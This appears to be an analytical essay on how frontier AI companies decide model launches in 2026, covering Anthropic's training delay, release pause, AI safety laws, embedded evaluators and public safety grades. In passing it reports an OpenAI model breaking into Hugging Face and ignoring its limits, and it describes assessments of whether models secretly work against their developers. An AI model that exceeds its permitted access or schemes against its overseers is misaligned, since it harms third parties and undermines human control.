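CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applies the six-week delay to the public release, but it also quotes Amodei describing a pause with no fixed length that lasts until the classifiers improve. Eadicicco distinguishes the six-week delay from the open-ended pause. Anthropic could therefore start training its next model in January while still holding back finished ones.

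The release pause and the training delay also address different risks. The pause is meant to stop customers from misusing a finished model, while the delay concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

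Amodei disclosed the internal limit in one sentence, without naming the model. He used the past tense, so the limit may already have ended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on reviews before internal deployment, so the company had a process for such cases by August. Limiting internal use of its best model could slow Anthropic's progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI.

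The release pause is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's launches, because the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before Amodei disclosed the pause.

The likeliest explanation is that the pause covers only models more capable than those two. Amodei wrote that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard "more capable models require", and Eadicicco treats Anthropic's recent Mythos and Fable releases as updates to existing models. Anthropic also offered Mythos 5.2 to selected organisations, not as a general release. Anthropic may also, or instead, have begun the pause after 9 November, which Amodei's word "recently" would allow.

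Fable 5.2 is still an awkward case, because it was a general release and uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. That model is clearly better at cyber work than its predecessor. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the earlier model's results in finding flaws in the Firefox browser. Yet Anthropic described Fable's safeguards as only as robust as the previous version's. If more capable models need stronger classifiers, Anthropic must have thought the existing ones had some margin to spare. It gave the public no way to see how much margin was left or which model would exceed it.

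Earlier work supports the reason for the pause. In October Zhang and colleagues, who work on Anthropic's safeguards, described a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering. It flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June it had found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. A company that discovers such misuse has good grounds to doubt its filters. But the method can't replace filters, because it runs only after Claude has answered, and a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million harmless conversations.

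### Is it publicity?

Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype. Tech Trenches makes this accusation at length, starting with the dates of the training delay. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, that Anthropic alone decides when it has made enough progress, and that the products that bring in this quarter's revenue still arrived on schedule.

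The blog Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic disclosed the delay twice. Its S-1 filing in October listed a delay of "more than a month" as a business risk, and after the company had sold its shares, Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible behaviour. This is a fair criticism of how Anthropic presented the delay, but its appearance in a prospectus also makes it more credible. Tech Trenches concedes that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

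The argument from timing is weaker. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic's warnings this year have all come close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits it can't prove anyone planned this. Anthropic launched a model on 22 September, published its S-1 on 26 October, launched two more models on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. Any date in that period is within 17 days of one of those events, so a warning issued at random would have looked suspicious too.

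A company can also delay a launch out of sincere concern for safety and still benefit from the delay. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that slower progress would be strategically useful to the leading developers because it would give them time to deal with imbalances created by rapid advances. Similarly, Nolan suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers. That competition rewards pauses that draw public attention without inconveniencing customers.

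A company that kept a decision to delay, restrict or cancel a launch secret would avoid accusations of seeking publicity, but nobody could hold it to that decision. Companies' disclosures are still selective. Amodei has written of Anthropic's safety documents that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

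### Telling a costly decision from a cheap signal

Suppose that holding back a model costs the company K in lost sales and lost lead. The company gains B from the publicity, and avoids expected losses of A to itself, such as lawsuits or a scandal over a failure. A company that cares only about its own interests will hold the model back whenever A + B is greater than K. The decision is therefore evidence of concern for other people only when:

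**K > A + B**

If a delay costs $200 million, brings good publicity worth $50 million and saves the company $100 million in expected losses, a purely selfish company would launch on schedule. A company that delays anyway must value the safety of others at $50 million or more, unless it has misjudged the figures. If the delay costs only $120 million, the selfish company would delay too.

Outsiders can't measure K or B, but some facts help them estimate both. K is probably high if the company gave up something customers were ready to buy, or if a rival gained from its absence. B is probably low if the news was unflattering or the company did not choose when it came out. Independent records of the original plan, or an outside assessor with a say in when the delay ends, would make any claim more believable.

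When a government forces a company to restrict a model, the restriction is not evidence of the company's own caution. Anthropic, for example, disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of export restrictions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company for some choices made at substantial cost and finds others deeply disappointing. He adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's decisions in ways that are not obvious.

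| Decision | What the company gave up | What outsiders can check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview** | Up to four months of general sales, and part of its lead | The restriction from April, but not the February start | Probably costly |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | Up to 27 days, some training, and wider sales of its best cyber abilities | The limits and interruptions, which customers experience | Costly, but the company also had much to lose from another breach |
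| **Muse** | Undisclosed | Almost nothing | Impossible to judge |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra** | A flagship release for up to about two months | The missing release | Costly, with little flattering publicity |
| **Anthropic's release pause** | Some launches, which it has not named | Nothing until it names the models or the start date | Unproven |
| **Anthropic's internal limit** | Some research speed | Little, unless embedded evaluators report on it | Unproven |
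| **Anthropic's training delay** | At least six weeks of a lead that is usually a few months | The disclosure in the S-1 | Probably real, cost uncertain |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example of a company accepting bad publicity to address a safety problem. OpenAI had to accept headlines about a model that exceeded its authority, and a rival launched in the meantime. But OpenAI also had a strong interest in avoiding another incident. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face, another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new restrictions, and businesses don't want to buy an agent that ignores its limits. A company with no concern for outsiders might therefore have made the same decision.

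Anthropic's training delay shows that what a company gives up can differ greatly from what the public gains. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem worried, as the share price rose that day.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low, and it leaves out any benefit from better security. The 14-day waiting period drew less attention but could have a larger effect. Lifland expects it to delay full automation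 of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over more of its research.

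## How far do laws and outside reviewers limit the company's choice?

Laws in the EU and some US states require the largest AI companies to assess severe risks and to publish how they do it. The companies still mostly decide how much risk is acceptable and when to launch. Outside reviewers can embarrass a company, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced terms that would let reviewers stop a release. The US government has more power, and in June 2026 it used export rules against two Anthropic models that were already on sale.

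### What the laws require before a launch

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models (including by attacking them), reduce the systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the code's safety and security chapter into a sample company policy. Under this policy, the developer runs light tests during training, for example each time the effective computing power doubles, and a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. It always analyses the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It may go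 ahead only if it considers the risk acceptable, which it decides using risk tiers it defines itself. METR notes that the code does not prescribe the tiers in the sample.

Companies that sign the code must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if they provide an interim report. They must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company can't find qualified evaluators. The AI Office does not approve models in advance, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the code.

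California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model assisting with weapons, from the model itself carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks, or from a loss of control over it.

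New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits, starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires them.

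| Law | Before a launch | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **California SB 53** | Publish a safety framework and a summary of the risk assessments | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Much the same as in California | The attorney general and a new state office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

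The EU could fine a company with annual revenue of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which the same company would take in about ten minutes to earn in revenue. The state laws therefore depend heavily on companies' concern for their reputation, since a public finding that a company lied about safety would probably cost it more than the fine.

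### From a public promise to a legal duty

Before these laws, a company that ignored its own safety framework mainly risked criticism. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The attorney general can compare the framework with the company's records and statements, and seek a fine if they don't match.

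If a company's framework promises an expert biological review before every major release, skipping one to meet a launch date would break the company's duty to comply with that framework. Publishing a system card that implies the review took place could be a second violation.

A company can lower this legal risk by promising less. SB 53 allows it to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect, though it gave other reasons and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision.

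A company can also write one document for the regulator and a more ambitious one for everyone else. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar purpose. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, but it requires the developer to comply only with the framework it publishes under the law. The consequences of breaking the more ambitious promises may therefore be mostly reputational.

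California has shown it is willing to take a developer to court. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case may rest on laws other than SB 53, but Bonta's office enforces that law too.

### The US government and launches in 2026

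Congress has not required federal review of AI models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine major new models before and after release. The US government was also among the early testers of Astra's advanced cyber abilities. These voluntary arrangements let officials find problems, but they don't require a company to get official approval before launching.

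The June export restrictions were compulsory. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, possibly because a company selling access online can't easily tell which users are foreign nationals.

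Anthropic had judged Fable 5 suitable for the public, but the government could override that judgement without an AI safety law. An order issued after release is still a poor substitute for a required review before launch, because customers already have access and staff had no official standard to test against beforehand.

In September the government returned to voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising internal controls, a board committee and outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord is not legally enforceable, but it could still influence companies, because a company that signed a public promise with the president would be embarrassed to have no evaluator at all. It is much less useful for settling what the evaluator may see.

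### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Outside testers often get a nearly finished model for a few days. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators should be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. They could then check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which an outsider who only receives a model can't do.

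Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

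| Tier | What evaluators may see | What they may publish | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| **Second** | More internal information | Their findings, without approval but with redactions | Nobody announced |
| **Third** | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is working on red-teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard tests. Anthropic said its partnerships with organizations other than METR are at an early stage and give them more limited access and publication rights than METR has.

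Financial ties make it harder for outside reviewers to be independent. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it also sells help with using AI, so it benefits when businesses trust the models.

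Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October, according to a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Talks with Anthropic had become more open by 8 October, and its published terms don't let it veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may criticise them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

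Two reviews that METR published on 5 November show how useful and how limited such access can be. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described this work as separate from the embedded evaluators, but it also relied on confidential data and allowed redactions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement matters because developers usually decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. But METR published it nearly four months after 15 July, too late to affect what Anthropic had done with those models in the meantime.

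In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the evidence could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR, and that Anthropic has to be judicious about information that is both commercially valuable and relevant to safety.

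Anthropic has announced no terms that let an evaluator block a launch, and it has written that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". An evaluator who objects can raise the problem internally and later publish it. The threat of publication works best while the company can still change its plans, so an evaluator who reports months after a release has much less influence over that launch.

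### Has OpenAI matched the pledge?

OpenAI has started to admit outside evaluators, but it has not matched Anthropic's arrangement with METR. In September, Altman promised evaluators employee-level access. The pilots that OpenAI announced with four organisations on 16 November all offer narrower access than that.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff the assessors may speak to |
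| **Goodfire** | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| **METR** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run in the first phase |
| **Transluce** | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of its scope. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be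 enough* (2026) found that the pilot gives much more restricted access than Altman had promised.

The rule on interviews is particularly restrictive. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what staff say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that a manager had cut a test to meet a deadline, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Apollo could disclose only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

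Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

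Some of the terms are better than the criticism suggests. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, and it will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. Its full, unredacted report will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so the directors who can halt a release will have a source of information besides the executives. The two organisations also plan a longer assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform release decisions. That would come closer to what Altman promised, but they have not settled the details.

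### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Outside reviewers' voluntary access lasts only as long as the company allows it, and Amodei has called for binding rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he argued the release of a model that fails high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the accompanying framework, which would require independent evaluators with no financial ties to the developer. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing lenient ones.

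In November, Amodei set out five elements for a federal law:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance
- control over the pace of frontier development

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's CEO wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further. The CEO also opposes letting companies use compliance as a shield against lawsuits.

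The power to block a release would change launch decisions the most, because a government could then set the safety standard that companies now set for themselves. The other requirements would mainly improve the evidence. Mowshowitz supports them but doubts they are strong enough to constrain companies. He thinks xAI or Meta could satisfy a reporting rule without taking it seriously, and that Anthropic could too if it chose. An audit also achieves little if the auditor can only confirm that a report exists.

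Another objection is regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. Heavy testing requirements cost a small developer a larger share of its budget, and Anthropic has already built much of what it wants the law to require. It is also helping to pay for evaluation capacity that would be in demand under such a law. A revenue threshold like California's would protect most start-ups, and independent assignment of evaluators would reduce Anthropic's influence. Amodei's support for state laws and lawsuits also counts against the idea that he only wants convenient rules. Anthropic may still have a commercial motive, but lawmakers can judge each requirement by its effects.

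Opponents also warn that slowing American companies would help China. Amodei partly agrees, and he rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he argues that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can keep its lead through chip export controls while seeking a safety agreement with China. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. If they are right, a few extra weeks of testing would do little harm to the American position, but if the lead is only a few months, repeated delays could use it up, so a law would need some way to adjust the pace.

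### Public grades

The Future of Life Institute tries to influence companies by grading them in public. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' survey answers. Each expert chose how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 |
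|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The grades measure company practices, so a C+ does not show much about whether a particular model is safe to release. The evidence ends on 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The institute's priorities also affect the scores. One indicator covers whether a company answered the survey, and another covers whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised.

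There is little evidence that the index changes what companies do. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place after publishing a more detailed framework, but the Future of Life Institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned promises to pause, despite three earlier editions of the index. The panel recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, but they do not appear to have done so.

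Ratings have worked better elsewhere. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred companies that received environmental ratings. Those with poor ratings later improved more than the others, mainly in heavily regulated industries and where improvement was cheap. If AI companies behave similarly, bad grades could lead them to publish a missing policy but probably not to delay a profitable launch. Stricter laws might also make the grades more effective.

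### What the company still decides

For most launches, a company still chooses the date, the number of testers, the methods, the capability thresholds and how much residual risk to accept. It also decides the order of any reviews the law doesn't require. But a large developer must now put some of these choices in writing, and can face a penalty if it misrepresents them.

Compulsory reviews could leave less time to test for other harms. In the earlier example, a biological review used ten of the team's 24 tester-weeks. Legally required reports take additional time, often from the same specialists, and a regulator can spot a missing report far more easily than a weak test for flattery. Companies don't publish how they divide their testing time, so there is no direct evidence of how often compulsory reviews displace other tests.

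The law sometimes returns a dropped risk to a company's reviews, as the EU code did with manipulation after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Developers following the code should also look for other large-scale risks to public health and fundamental rights, which gives a safety team some grounds to ask for time to review risks beyond the four the code names.

Other laws protect some of the people whom the catastrophic risk rules leave out. California requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and families have sued OpenAI and Google for wrongful death. These lawsuits increase the company's expected loss from harm to vulnerable users, so even a manager who ranks reviews by reputational risk has more reason to test for that harm.

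Fraud is easier to neglect because it mostly costs the victims, not the company. A model that helps criminals take $500 each from a million people causes $500 million of harm, but SB 53's threshold is $1 billion from a single incident, and this harm is both smaller and spread over many incidents. A team that has finished its compulsory reviews could leave the fraud tests until after launch without breaking SB 53.
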